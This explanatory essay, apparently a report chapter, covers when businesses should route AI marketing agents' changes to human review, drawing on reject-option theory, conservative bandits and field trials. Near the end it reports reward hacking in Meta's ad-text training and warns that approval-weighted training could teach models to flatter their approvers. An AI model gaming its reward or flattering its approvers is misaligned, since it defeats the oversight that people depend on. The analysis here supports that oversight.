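Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as spam and ordinary email, and some can decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this reject option to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Under Chow's rule, the program answers only if the probability that its best answer is right meets a threshold. The threshold is 1 minus the loss from declining, measured as a fraction of the loss from an error.

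*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language-model agents. If a mistake costs four times as much as a person's time, the agent should act when it is at least 75% likely to be right and otherwise pass the decision to a person. The expected-loss test reduces to this threshold when reviewers never err and delay does no harm, so review is worthwhile whenever p is larger than c divided by the size of the harm.

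Reviewers make mistakes, and those mistakes affect which decisions are worth passing to them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients do better when the program answers even when its confidence is low. The paper proposes an alternative called learning to defer, which takes the reviewer's errors into account, and proves that the ordinary reject option is the special case in which the person's loss is the same on every decision. In experiments with partly artificial data, deferring improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system even when the simulated reviewers were biased or inconsistent.

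So at the shoe shop, the agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to what the marketing manager should review. The agent may be very unsure which of two headlines will sell more shoes, but so is the manager. For the knee claim, though, the manager can ask to see a medical study. The shop should therefore send the manager the claims, not the headlines.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) models the cost of deferring as a fixed cost for consulting the person plus a cost for the person's mistakes. The fixed cost corresponds to c, and the mistakes correspond to the errors behind q and f. A company can estimate those errors from its approval records. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how software can learn when to defer from only samples of an expert's decisions. But a shop that considers four product claims a year will take a long time to collect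 a useful sample.

### When nobody knows the odds

The test's weak point is that somebody has to supply p and R. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a program to decline. The case may be ambiguous, meaning that the program has seen many similar examples with different outcomes, or it may be novel, meaning that it is unlike anything in the program's data.

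Headline swaps are ambiguous. After 500 of them, the shop might know that about 30% do worse than the headline they replace, but not which ones. The knee claim is novel, so its p of 0.2 is a guess, and its R is an even less reliable guess because nobody has ever sued the shop. The test is therefore most precise for small, familiar changes where a wrong answer does little harm.

One remedy is to find the value at which the answer changes. With the other figures unchanged, reviewing the knee claim pays as long as p is above about 4%. The owner only has to decide whether the chance of trouble from an unchecked medical claim could plausibly be below 4%, not whether it is 10% or 40%. Similarly, review pays as long as R is above about $6,500. Chow's rule also depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020)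 points out that a program with a threshold of 80% makes the same decision whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

Sometimes the turning point falls in the middle of the plausible range, as it might for a first experiment with prices. I'd lean towards review there, because a person's findings are more useful on the first few cases than on the five-hundredth.

An agent may not be able to estimate p reliably itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. The researchers used these choices to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged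 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some comments.

The models also differed in how much risk they accepted. When the researchers told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, some acted at about 54%, while others handed off most decisions even above 91%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted which it would do. These were small or older models, and newer ones may judge themselves better. But a company that swaps one model for another could unintentionally change how often its agent asks for help.

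When mistakes cost four times as much as review, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice 62% of the time. Telling it the costs raised this to 64%, and letting it reason at length as well raised it to 79%. After the researchers trained it to calculate the expected cost step by step, it was right almost every time when given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made one up and was right about 84% of the time. Estimating p is harder than the arithmetic, so a company does better to take p from its decision log and let ordinary software compare the costs.

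### Changes that can be undone

R measures how irreversible a change is, and managers have long used a rougher version of the idea. In Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, Jeff Bezos compared decisions to doors. A one-way door is a decision that is impossible or hard to reverse, so it calls for slow deliberation. A two-way door is a decision that the company can easily reverse, so a small group or a single person with good judgement should make it quickly. Bezos warned that large organisations tend to use the slow process for reversible decisions too, and so become timid and experiment too little. He added in a footnote that companies that habitually use the quick process for one-way decisions "go extinct before they get large."

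The footnote matters more for an agent than it did for Amazon's managers, because an agent can make a great many decisions in a few hours. It is also easy to misjudge which decisions are reversible. Software can restore an old price in a second, but customers who saw the shoe at $80 may refuse to pay $90 again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes sending an email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible. A company can therefore let the agent draft emails freely and require approval before it sends them.

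Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind list other task features that should affect how much authority to hand over. Several correspond to terms in the test. Criticality is the size of L and R, and uncertainty relates to p. Verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result, affects both q and d. A budget change that loses $50 a day costs the shop much more if it notices next quarter rather than tomorrow, even though the setting is equally reversible.

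This suggests an option between approving a change and ignoring it. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead while a person is notified, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. The middle tier shortens d without delaying the change. Suppose a bad budget move loses $50 a day and would normally run for a week. If 30% of moves are bad, and a person who reads the notice reverses half of those after one day, each notice saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 6 × $50 = $45, which is well worth a few minutes of reading.

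AWS recommends a time limit on actions awaiting approval, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. For a product claim, the safe default is surely not to publish. If silence counts as consent, q drops to zero whenever the reviewer is away.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a shorter rule. The agent asks a person for approval when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The list is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of p. But a list of every irreversible action would require approval for every routine email, since emails can't be unsent. The list should contain only irreversible actions with a large R, such as a message to the whole customer base.

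Companies can also make R smaller. Sending a new email to 500 customers before the other 49,500 limits most kinds of damage to about 1% of what it would have been. This works less well for the knee claim, because a single screenshot is enough for a complaint.

### Approving a range instead of a change

A person can approve a rule once and let the agent make any change that satisfies it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the set of permitted actions a delegation envelope and notes that institutions already delegate this way. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and escalates or does nothing outside it. Some conditions need judgement, such as whether a headline makes a medical claim, and the confidence required for these rises with the severity of a mistake. The shop might accept 95% confidence for one advertisement with a small audience but require 99.9% for an email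 to everyone.

Envelopes make review cheaper. If the manager spends $300 of time approving a set of rules that covers 200 changes, review costs $1.50 a change, compared with $10 for reading each one.

An envelope restricts what the agent may try, but the agent could still lose a lot by trying it. Bandit algorithms, the family of learning methods that includes Thompson sampling, can do badly at the start, while they are still trying options out. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a manager who wants such an algorithm to improve a website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point. They require that, on every day *t*,

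total reward so far ≥ (1 − a) × t × baseline's daily reward

The baseline is what the company does already, and *a* is the share of baseline earnings it is willing to risk, 0.1 in this case. Suppose the shop's usual campaign earns $500 a day. The required total then rises by $450 a day, so each day on the usual campaign adds $50 of room for experiments. After ten days, the shop has $500 of room. A new campaign that might earn as little as $250 a day could use up $200 of that room daily, so the agent can run it for two days. A third day could break the limit, so the agent returns to the usual campaign unless the results so far have ruled out the worst case.

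Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, does this automatically. Each round, it picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. It then adds the baseline's known earnings to pessimistic estimates for that option and the non-baseline options it has already tried. If the total stays above the limit, it tries the option; otherwise, it plays the baseline. The guarantee holds with a high probability, which the company chooses.

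The safety limit adds a shortfall relative to an unrestricted algorithm. This shortfall is roughly proportional to 1/a, so halving the permitted loss roughly doubles it. Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm under the same limit can do much better. In their simulations with a 10% limit, though, the long-run average came close to that of an unrestricted algorithm. Building up all the room for losses before starting to experiment leads to a much larger shortfall.

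A manager can therefore set one number and let the agent experiment without asking each time. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to a baseline strategy that takes different actions in different situations, which is closer to how a company runs its marketing. Because the limit applies to the running total, an agent whose total is well above the required minimum may still earn very little on a given day. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter limit: the expected reward must reach the required share in every round. The shop's agent could then never choose a campaign that it expected to earn $250, however far its total was above the minimum. A business that has to pay suppliers every Friday might prefer the stricter limit.

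Both versions need a fair estimate of what the baseline would have earned. The algorithm can learn this as it runs and loses little by doing so, but Wu and colleagues' main guarantee assumes that average rewards stay the same. If shoe sales drop in January, last autumn's baseline will make new ideas look worse than they are. Keeping a random group of customers on the usual campaign avoids this.

The limit also covers only the rewards that the agent measures. The knee claim would probably raise sales, so it would pass easily and even give the agent more room to experiment. A conservative bandit controls the L × d part of the loss, so it has to work inside an envelope that excludes changes with a large R.

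### Cumulative drift

Budget increases compound, just as bid increases do. If the shop lets its agent raise an ad's daily budget by up to 20% at a time, ten increases of 20% would take it from $50 to about $310 ($50 × 1.2¹⁰).

A second limit, measured from the last budget that a person approved, prevents this. If the agent may go no more than 50% above that figure, it can raise $50 to $60 and then to $72, but the next rise stops at $75. Only a person's approval should reset the starting point, because if automatic rises reset it too, the agent could keep making small rises indefinitely. The approval request should also show the total rise since the last approval, since a manager who would readily approve "up 4% since yesterday" might think harder about "up 50% since 1 March".

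Medical regulators have studied the same problem under the name bio-creep. A new drug may be approved for being not much worse than the existing one, and the next drug for being not much worse than that. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They measured how often the software detected a disease and how often it correctly ruled one out. The updates alternated between making the first measure slightly worse and making the second slightly worse, and each improved the other measure by half as much. A test that compared each update only with the last approved version kept approving updates until the software was clearly worse on both measures. Comparing each update with every version approved so far prevented the decline.

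In another simulation, updates improved the software for a while, then alternately made it worse and better. Testing them only against the original version performed about as badly as approving everything, because the software could lose almost all its progress and still beat the original. If the shop's cost per sale has fallen from $20 to $15 since March, a rule that only requires the agent to beat $20 would let the cost rise most of the way back. The agent's spending limits should be measured from the last approved baseline, and its results should also have to hold up against the best version approved since then.

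Drift in wording is harder to measure. An agent might change "cushioned for comfort" to "kind to your knees", then to "protects your knees", and finally to "prevents knee injuries". Each phrase is close to the one before, so any check on the wording should compare each new phrase with the claims a person approved, not with the phrase it replaces.

Baselines also go out of date. Feng and colleagues' error controls assume fairly stable conditions, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that controls of this kind can fail when the data change over time. A shop's budget from March may be quite wrong for December. Giving each approved baseline an expiry date forces someone to recheck it, though this adds a few reviews.

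### Widening and withdrawing authority

If a company begins by reviewing most changes, it makes sense to decide for each type of change when to stop, because p and R differ so much between types. For example, a thousand good bids are no evidence that the agent understands medicine.

Suppose the agent has made *n* independent changes of one type and none was harmful. If the true rate of harm is *r*, the chance of that record is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, or the 95% upper bound, is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small. Drug-safety researchers call this approximation the rule of three. After 100 harmless changes, the bound is about 3%. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 harmless changes.

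The bound becomes more useful when the company compares it with the cost of review. Skipping a $20 review is clearly justified when the upper bound multiplied by the harm comes to less than $20. (This favours review slightly, since it assumes a perfect reviewer and ignores waiting.)

| Clean cases | Upper bound on rate of harm | Largest harm for which the agent can skip a $20 review |
|---|---|---|
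| 30 | 10% | $200 |
| 100 | 3% | $667 |
| 300 | 1% | $2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $20,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | $2,000,000 |

If a bad budget move costs the shop $500, 100 moves without harm are enough to let the agent make them alone. The same arithmetic can determine when to withdraw that permission. One harmful move in 100 raises the upper bound on the harm rate to about 4.7%, or $23.50 a move, and a person must then approve each move until the agent has made about 20 more without trouble. Tomašev and colleagues note that people tend to withdraw trust in automation quickly after an unexpected error. A rule fixed in advance can keep a useful agent from losing permission too soon, while still protecting the company from harmful moves.

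The company also has to set the number of cases in advance. An agent that causes harm in 3% of cases will eventually handle 100 in a row without causing harm if the company keeps restarting the count.

The cases must also be independent. A hundred headlines built on one template and launched on the same morning are closer to one case than to a hundred. Someone must have looked for harm, too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study searched for side effects, how many patients it followed and for how long. A week without complaints is weak evidence that an advertisement is harmless, because complaints have had little time to arrive.

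Review can make an agent look more reliable than it is, an effect that *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls masking. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, the agent's success rate is 67% before correction, and a reviewer who fixes 70% of the errors raises it to 90%. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the agent no longer needs a reviewer, even though the improvement came from the reviewer. The decision log should therefore keep the agent's original proposal beside the version that went out, and count a proposal that needed correcting against the agent.

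Azevedo also calculates how much review a quality target requires. If 80% of finished work must be good, the agent is right 55% of the time, and the reviewer repairs 65% of the errors, people have to review at least 85% of the agent's output. By the same formula, an agent that was right 75% of the time would need review on only about 31%. The company can therefore reduce review gradually as the agent improves, instead of switching it off.

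Old evidence should count for less as conditions change, as it does in Azevedo's model. The reason to discount it is clearer when the agent's underlying AI model is updated, since the record then describes software that the shop no longer uses. After each update, the shop could again require human approval for costly changes until the agent's new record is good enough to let it make them alone.

None of this works for harms that are both rare and severe. If a type of change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $2 million, the expected loss is $200 a change, so a $20 review pays for itself if it catches more than a tenth of the bad cases. But the agent has a 99% chance of making 100 such changes without incident. As the table shows, skipping review would be justified only after 300,000 clean cases, which is more than most shops will ever have. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating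 safety signals* likewise warns that a drug trial in which nobody suffers a particular side effect doesn't show that the drug never causes it.

Expected loss also understates the danger that rare, large losses pose to a small company. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $2 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $200, but a shop that spends $600 a day on advertising would survive only the $200 loss. The shop should keep requiring human approval for changes that carry such a risk, however good the agent's record looks, or prevent the agent from making them.

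## Field experiments on messaging agents with and without active marketers

Customers stop noticing messages they have seen many times, so a company that lets an agent choose freely from a list of approved messages needs to know how long the agent can go without new ones. Aampe, the company behind the message-scoring method described earlier, has published three large field trials of its agents. One continued for seven months after the marketers stopped work.

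### Eleven months on a delivery app

Jeunen and colleagues ran that trial on an unnamed app that delivers restaurant meals, groceries and other goods. It covered 8.8 million people who had not used the app for some time. The researchers randomly assigned 90% of them to Aampe's agents, which chose the content, timing and channel of each message. The other 10% kept getting the app's usual rule-based messages. For the first four months, marketers worked alongside the agents, curating the content, audiences and strategy. The marketers then stopped, and for the next seven months the agents kept learning from people's responses but could choose only from the existing library of message parts.

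The trial counted the days each person was active in the app. The table shows how far the agents' group exceeded the ordinary group, with margins of error.

| Days per person with | Marketers active (4 months) | Marketers absent (7 months) | Share of the lift lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app opening from a notification | +65.3% ± 1.31 | +57% ± 0.11 | 12% |
| Any positive activity | +2.8% ± 0.19 | +2.4% ± 0.21 | 15% |
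| A sign of interest in buying | +0.3% ± 0.23 | +0.2% ± 0.27 | 26% |
| A conversion | +0.3% ± 0.24 | +0.2% ± 0.27 | 26% |

After the marketers left, the agents still got more activity than ordinary messaging did, but their effect on sales was tiny throughout. Compared with ordinary messaging, the agents produced about 0.3% more conversion days per person while the marketers were active and about 0.2% more afterwards. The interval for the later period, −0.07% to +0.47%, includes zero, so the agents may not have been adding any conversions by then.

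App opens from notifications are much easier to raise, because each extra notification gives people another chance to open the app from one. Jeunen and colleagues don't report how many messages each group received, so part of the 65% could come from sending more. The margin of ±0.11 on the later figure may be a misprint, because it is a twelfth of the earlier margin and three extra months of data can't explain that difference.

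The agents did better in one category of goods that mattered to the business, where conversion days rose by 1.2% (± 0.62) while the marketers were active. The overall rise across the app was only 0.3%, so some of those orders may have replaced orders elsewhere in the app. The researchers checked that the value of sales rose in proportion to conversions, so people weren't simply placing smaller orders.

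### Why the lift fell

Jeunen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two periods to human management, which they say adds a "performance premium" worth 12% to 26% of the lift. For conversions, the data are too noisy to support this. If the errors in the two periods are independent, the fall is 0.1 percentage points, plus or minus about 0.36. For an app that sells $100 million of goods a year to customers like these, stopping the marketers' work might then cost up to $460,000 a year or gain up to $260,000. The fall in active days is clearer, at 0.4 points, plus or minus about 0.28.

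Even a clear fall wouldn't show that the marketers' absence caused it, because the researchers didn't randomise who had marketers and when. Every user in the agents' group had marketers for the first four months and none afterwards. Comparing them with the ordinary group in each period accounts for anything that affects everyone equally, such as a holiday, but other differences between the periods could still explain a fall.

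Several other things could have reduced the lift over those months. The audience consisted of lapsed customers, and those easiest to win back may have returned early. The app's staff may have kept improving the ordinary messages, which would narrow the gap even if the agents got no worse. People may also have grown used to the agents' style. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest experiment on badges, the small marks that show an app has something new for the user. The badges raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after launch, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%, even though the badges stayed in place.

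Effects can also grow over time. In a test of how many advertisements to play on the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. The agents in the delivery trial were still learning, which should have improved their results. If it did, the ageing library lowered results by more than the measured fall.

The timing of the fall is more informative than its size. The lift rose while the marketers were active, levelled off for the first four months after they stopped, and declined towards the end of the trial. The early rise could have come from the marketers' work, the agents' learning or both. If the agents had needed constant attention, their results should have dropped soon after the marketers left. The four-month delay fits better with a library that gradually became less effective, although a change in the audience could produce the same pattern.

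The fall doesn't capture everything people contributed, because the remaining lift also depended on their work: after the marketers stopped, the agents were still choosing among components that people had written. The marketers also gave up content, audiences and strategy all at once, so it is unclear which of the three changes, if any, caused the fall.

The researchers could have resolved much of this uncertainty with a third group. At the end of the fourth month, they could have randomly divided the agents' users in two and had marketers keep updating the library for one half. The difference between the halves seven months later would have measured the value of new human work, since the same amount of time would have passed for both. The fall probably reflects both the lack of new human work and the passing of time, but without that group the proportions are unknown. All three researchers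 work for Aampe, which sells the agents, and outsiders would find the result hard to check because the app isn't named.

### Three weeks of extra messages

Aampe's earlier trial produced much more striking sales figures. Abboud and colleagues tested the agents for three weeks on 6.4 million users of an app that offers services such as taxi rides and food delivery. The agents promoted four of the app's features, three of which involved a purchase. The table gives 99% confidence intervals, in percentage points of the user base for interest and conversion and as relative increases for sales value.

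| Feature | Users showing interest | Users converting | Value of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase feature 1 | +0.70 to +0.83 | +0.42 to +0.48 | +14.12% to +22.62% |
| Purchase feature 2 | +1.76 to +1.92 | +0.30 to +0.36 | +25.35% to +43.39% |
| Purchase feature 3 | +1.30 to +1.44 | +0.07 to +0.13 | −0.31% to +22.55% |
| Opening an account | +2.37 to +2.45 | +0.21 to +0.25 | Not applicable |

For the first feature, the agents' group had four or five more converting users per 1,000. These results aren't directly comparable with the 0.3% from the delivery app, which was a relative change in conversion days across the whole app. A few extra users per 1,000 can be a large relative increase for a feature that few people use.

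The bigger problem is that both groups got the usual rule-based messages, and the agents' group got the agents' notifications as well. Its extra sales could therefore have come from better choices or simply from more messages. If the shoe shop's agent sent three additional emails a week and sales rose, the owner wouldn't know whether three randomly chosen emails would have done as well.

The researchers also changed the comparison after randomising. They used propensity score matching to pair users who had received at least one message with control users who hadn't, but whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to get one. But some of the agents' messages appeared inside the app when a user did something there, so the people who received them were already using it. A control user with a similar history might not have opened the app that week. Matching can't correct for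 differences that aren't in the records, and the narrow intervals account only for random noise, not for this error. Comparing everyone assigned to the agents with everyone assigned to ordinary messaging would have avoided the problem, though the measured effect would have been smaller.

Three weeks is also too short to see whether people tire of the extra messages. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test, lasting more than a year, in which Facebook filtered out irrelevant notifications. At first, people with the filter spent less time on Facebook than the control group, so a three-week trial would have favoured sending the irrelevant notifications. After a year, the people with the filter were spending more time on Facebook than the control group.

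### Fewer people opting out

Opt-outs are one early sign that people are tiring of messages. In *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (December 2025), Jeunen and Wheeler reported on an app that helps people file their income tax. They split 6.4 million users equally between Aampe's agents and the company's existing campaigns for two months before a national deadline. The existing campaigns were a strong baseline because staff had spent years adjusting their rules, while the agents started from scratch.

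The agents' messages led to 21% fewer email opt-outs than the rule-based ones, after adjusting for how many messages people saw. Opt-outs from the rule-based messages jumped whenever a campaign sent out a burst, while those from the agents' messages rose more gradually. Opt-outs matter more than a temporary dip in clicks because someone who has unsubscribed may never see another email from the company.

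Jeunen and Wheeler credit the agents with learning when not to send. They also say that message frequency was stable under the agents and that sending fewer messages didn't cause the improvement. Both could be true if the agents sent as many messages overall but avoided bad moments. The trial doesn't isolate timing from wording, though, so this explanation is only a guess. Some users also triggered several opt-outs each, possibly because of software faults or because they were leaving several mailing lists. The researchers therefore trust the direction of the result more than its precision.

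People in the agents' group also filed earlier, especially between three weeks and one week before the deadline. By the deadline the two groups' filing rates had converged, so the agents changed when people filed but not how many did. Earlier filing still helps a company whose support staff face a rush at the end. But an analyst who stopped the trial two weeks early would have mistaken earlier filing for extra filing. The shoe shop's agent could make the same mistake by counting January sales as extra when the buyers would otherwise have bought in February.

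### Trials outside the vendor

Google researchers ran the kind of comparison that Aampe's three-week trial lacked. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), they randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group got no messages. People in the other three got one message a day from a shared bank, in which each message was either written by behavioural experts or drafted by a language model and checked by the experts. In the first of these three groups, the system picked messages and times at random. In the second, it followed a fixed rule based on a survey about what stopped each person from exercising. In the third, a learning agent chose.

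Because these three groups received the same number of messages, any difference between them had to come from the choice of messages. In the first month, people with the learning agent increased their daily steps by 218 more than the random group and 238 more than the fixed-rule group. They had started from an average of about 5,600. The random group beat the group with no messages by only 78 steps, which could easily have been chance.

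The fixed rule came from behavioural theory and did no better than picking at random. It often sent people suggestions about using their surroundings, such as pavements or stairs, which might not have been nearby. Users disliked these messages most. The learning agent could respond to such failures, while the rule kept using people's answers from the day they joined. This is some reason for marketing teams to let people write the options but not the rule for choosing among them.

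The agent's lead shrank in the second month, to 147 steps over random choice and 135 over the fixed rule, and neither difference was statistically significant. Two months was the period the researchers had chosen in advance for their main test. They analysed only 7,711 of the participants, excluding those who walked too much to qualify or had too little step data. If people stopped wearing the tracker for reasons connected with the messages, excluding them could have distorted the comparison.

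University and hospital researchers have run longer trials, but on far fewer people. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, 2024) reports on 24 weeks of text messages to 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Daily steps rose by 19% in the group whose messages a learning agent chose, and by 1.6% in the group that got random choices from the same bank. Sending nothing was also an option, and the agent chose it less often, so its group received about 18% more messages by the trial's figures. This again makes it harder to tell whether the choice of messages or their number made the difference. The main analysis also fitted a straight line to each group's steps over the 24 weeks, which would tend to hide a late decline like the one on the delivery app.

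*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a six-month study of 60 diabetes patients. An algorithm chose each day's text from 128 that the researchers had written. After adjustment for differences between the groups, patients who got the texts took 13.6 percentage points more of their medication than those who got none, with a wide interval of 1.7 to 27.1 points. No group received generic texts, so the researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from personalisation.

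None of these trials had people update the messages for a while and then stop. They can support the claim that an agent chooses well from a fixed bank of messages for a month or two, and perhaps for six months, but they don't show what new messages would have added. Walking and taking pills also differ from buying shoes, partly because the participants had volunteered for help.

### When people set the discounts and the budget

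Evidence on actual purchases comes from a large American home-decor retailer that emails its customers a coupon every day. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, built software that picks one of five discounts for each customer: 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20%. The company had fixed the five values, and an employee set a limit on spending each day after talking to senior managers. The software then chose the discount *v* that gave the highest value of

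(1 − λv) × q(v)

where q(v) is the predicted chance that this customer buys at that discount, and λ is the number the employee controls. When λ is 1, the formula maximises expected revenue, and raising it makes the software less generous.

Suppose one customer has a 2% chance of buying with a 10% coupon and a 2.1% chance with a 20% coupon. With λ at 1, the scores are 0.018 and 0.0168, so the customer gets 10%. Another customer's chance rises from 1% to 1.5% with the bigger coupon. The scores are 0.009 and 0.012, so that customer gets 20%. If managers cut the budget, the employee can raise λ to 3, which changes what millions of people receive without the employee reviewing individual coupons. The second customer's scores become 0.007 and 0.006, so that customer now gets 10%.

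In a test on 20 million customers, this software sent coupons to half of them, and the company's older system, which grouped customers by hand-made rules, sent coupons to the other half on a matched budget. Over 11 days, the new software brought in 4.5% more revenue and 5.6% more profit. It sent only 2.9% more of the 20% coupons, but revenue from those coupons rose by 20.5%, a sign that it was sending them to customers who needed persuading. The researchers didn't retrain the prediction model during the test, so the result shows the benefit of better choices, not of continuous learning.

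As in Aampe's arrangement, people decide what the software may offer. But here a person stays involved every day through a single number, whereas the delivery app's marketers worked on the content and then left. A company could combine the two by letting an agent handle wording unattended for months while someone adjusts its discount budget each morning.

### How long a set of options lasts

The delivery trial is the only one of these experiments that shows what happened after people stopped adding options, and it suggests that results start to decline after about four months. That figure comes from one app and one kind of customer. How quickly results decline should depend on how often people see the same message. In the medication trial, each patient received about 177 texts over six months but only about 28 different ones, so the average text arrived more than six times.

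Discounts wear out differently because each one changes what the customer expects next. To measure this, Baek and colleagues gave 150,000 customers random coupons for 11 days. Among people offered a small discount, those who had seen only small ones in the previous five days bought 70% more often than those who had recently seen a large one. The 70% figure is rough, because the estimates varied widely with the number of days considered and fewer than one customer in a thousand bought on any given day. Creating new 20% coupons wouldn't fix this problem. The agent has to hold back large discounts for a while, or someone has to limit how often it can offer them.

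Some companies update their list of offers between rounds instead of continuously. For *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), Yang, Eckles and colleagues worked with the *Boston Globe* on offers to keep digital subscribers. In August 2018, they tested a single discount on a random sample of subscribers. For the second round, eleven months later, people drew up a new list of six options, including a thank-you email, a $20 gift card and several discounts. Software then used the results of the first test to decide which of them to give other subscribers. The researchers estimated a gain of $4–5 million over three years compared with the newspaper's usual practice, partly by projecting from six months of payments and reading habits.

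A large company can measure how quickly its message list loses its effect by adding new options for a random half of its customers and leaving the other half with the old list. Most companies have too few customers for this test. The delivery trial could measure active days to within about 0.2 percentage points because it had 8.8 million users. With 88,000 users divided in the same way, the margin would be about 2 points, ten times as wide, and a fall of 0.4 points would be too small to detect. The shoe shop would do better to schedule a review of its messages every three months, which is sooner than the delivery app's results began to decline.

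## Field experiments on people choosing, editing and overriding AI output

In the messaging trials, people wrote the options and agents chose among them. Many companies reverse or mix those roles. A person picks from texts that a model has drafted, makes an advertisement alongside an agent, or changes a price that software has set. Randomised experiments on all three arrangements provide fairly good evidence about when human changes make money, but much less about whether an approver notices mistakes.

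### Advertisers choosing from a model's drafts

Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on their ad text. An advertiser can run up to five versions at once, and may edit the suggestions, write other versions or ignore the tool. The tool's original model learned by imitating rewritten ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a replacement on click data.

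They first needed a way to score text that nobody had published yet. Meta had records of advertisers who had tried several texts of their own with the same picture, title and targeting. From these the researchers made about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a program that gives each text a score *r*. The scores predict winners by the formula

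P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A text that scores 0.3 higher has a 57% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

On pairs outside its training data, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, not much better than guessing. This is partly because the records are noisy. A text needed only 2,000 showings to qualify, which at a 3% click-through rate means about 60 clicks. Chance alone can shift that by 15 in either direction, so some of the winners were just lucky. Meta's software may also have shown the two texts to different kinds of people, the problem that Braun and Schwartz found in A/B tests.

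The researchers then had the language model write advertisements, scored them, and adjusted the model so that high-scoring text became more likely. They subtracted penalties from the scores for length and for differing too much from the original model. After too much of this training, the scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. This is reward hacking, in which training raises a model's score through flaws in the scoring instead of improving its work on the task. To avoid it, the researchers used an earlier version of the model, selected using a second reward model and a small set of human ratings.

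The trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 American advertisers. Half were randomly assigned the click-trained model, and the rest got an improved imitation model. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%, but the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with the click-trained model also created an average of 19.9 text variants each, compared with 16.8, although they made no more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take the extra variants as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better.

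Those extra variants make the click result harder to interpret. Meta's software favours the versions that perform best, and more variants give it more to choose from, so some of the 6.7% could come from the number of texts rather than their quality. The trial also can't show how much the advertisers' own judgement contributed, because advertisers in both groups decided what ran. To measure that, Meta would have needed a third group in which the model's texts ran without anyone selecting them.

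Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. They call the gain a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that follows only if the extra visitors buy about as often as the others. If the shoe shop pays by the click and the extra visitors buy nothing, the higher click-through rate costs it money.

The model learned once, from old advertisements, and did not update during the trial. For later versions, the researchers suggest weighting each text's click-through rate by how likely advertisers are to select it, which would teach the model to write what people approve. This weighting would help if advertisers reject drafts because they know something about their product, such as that a shoe isn't waterproof. But if they mostly pick text that flatters them, the model will learn to write it, and their approval will become less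 useful as a check.

### Making advertisements with an agent

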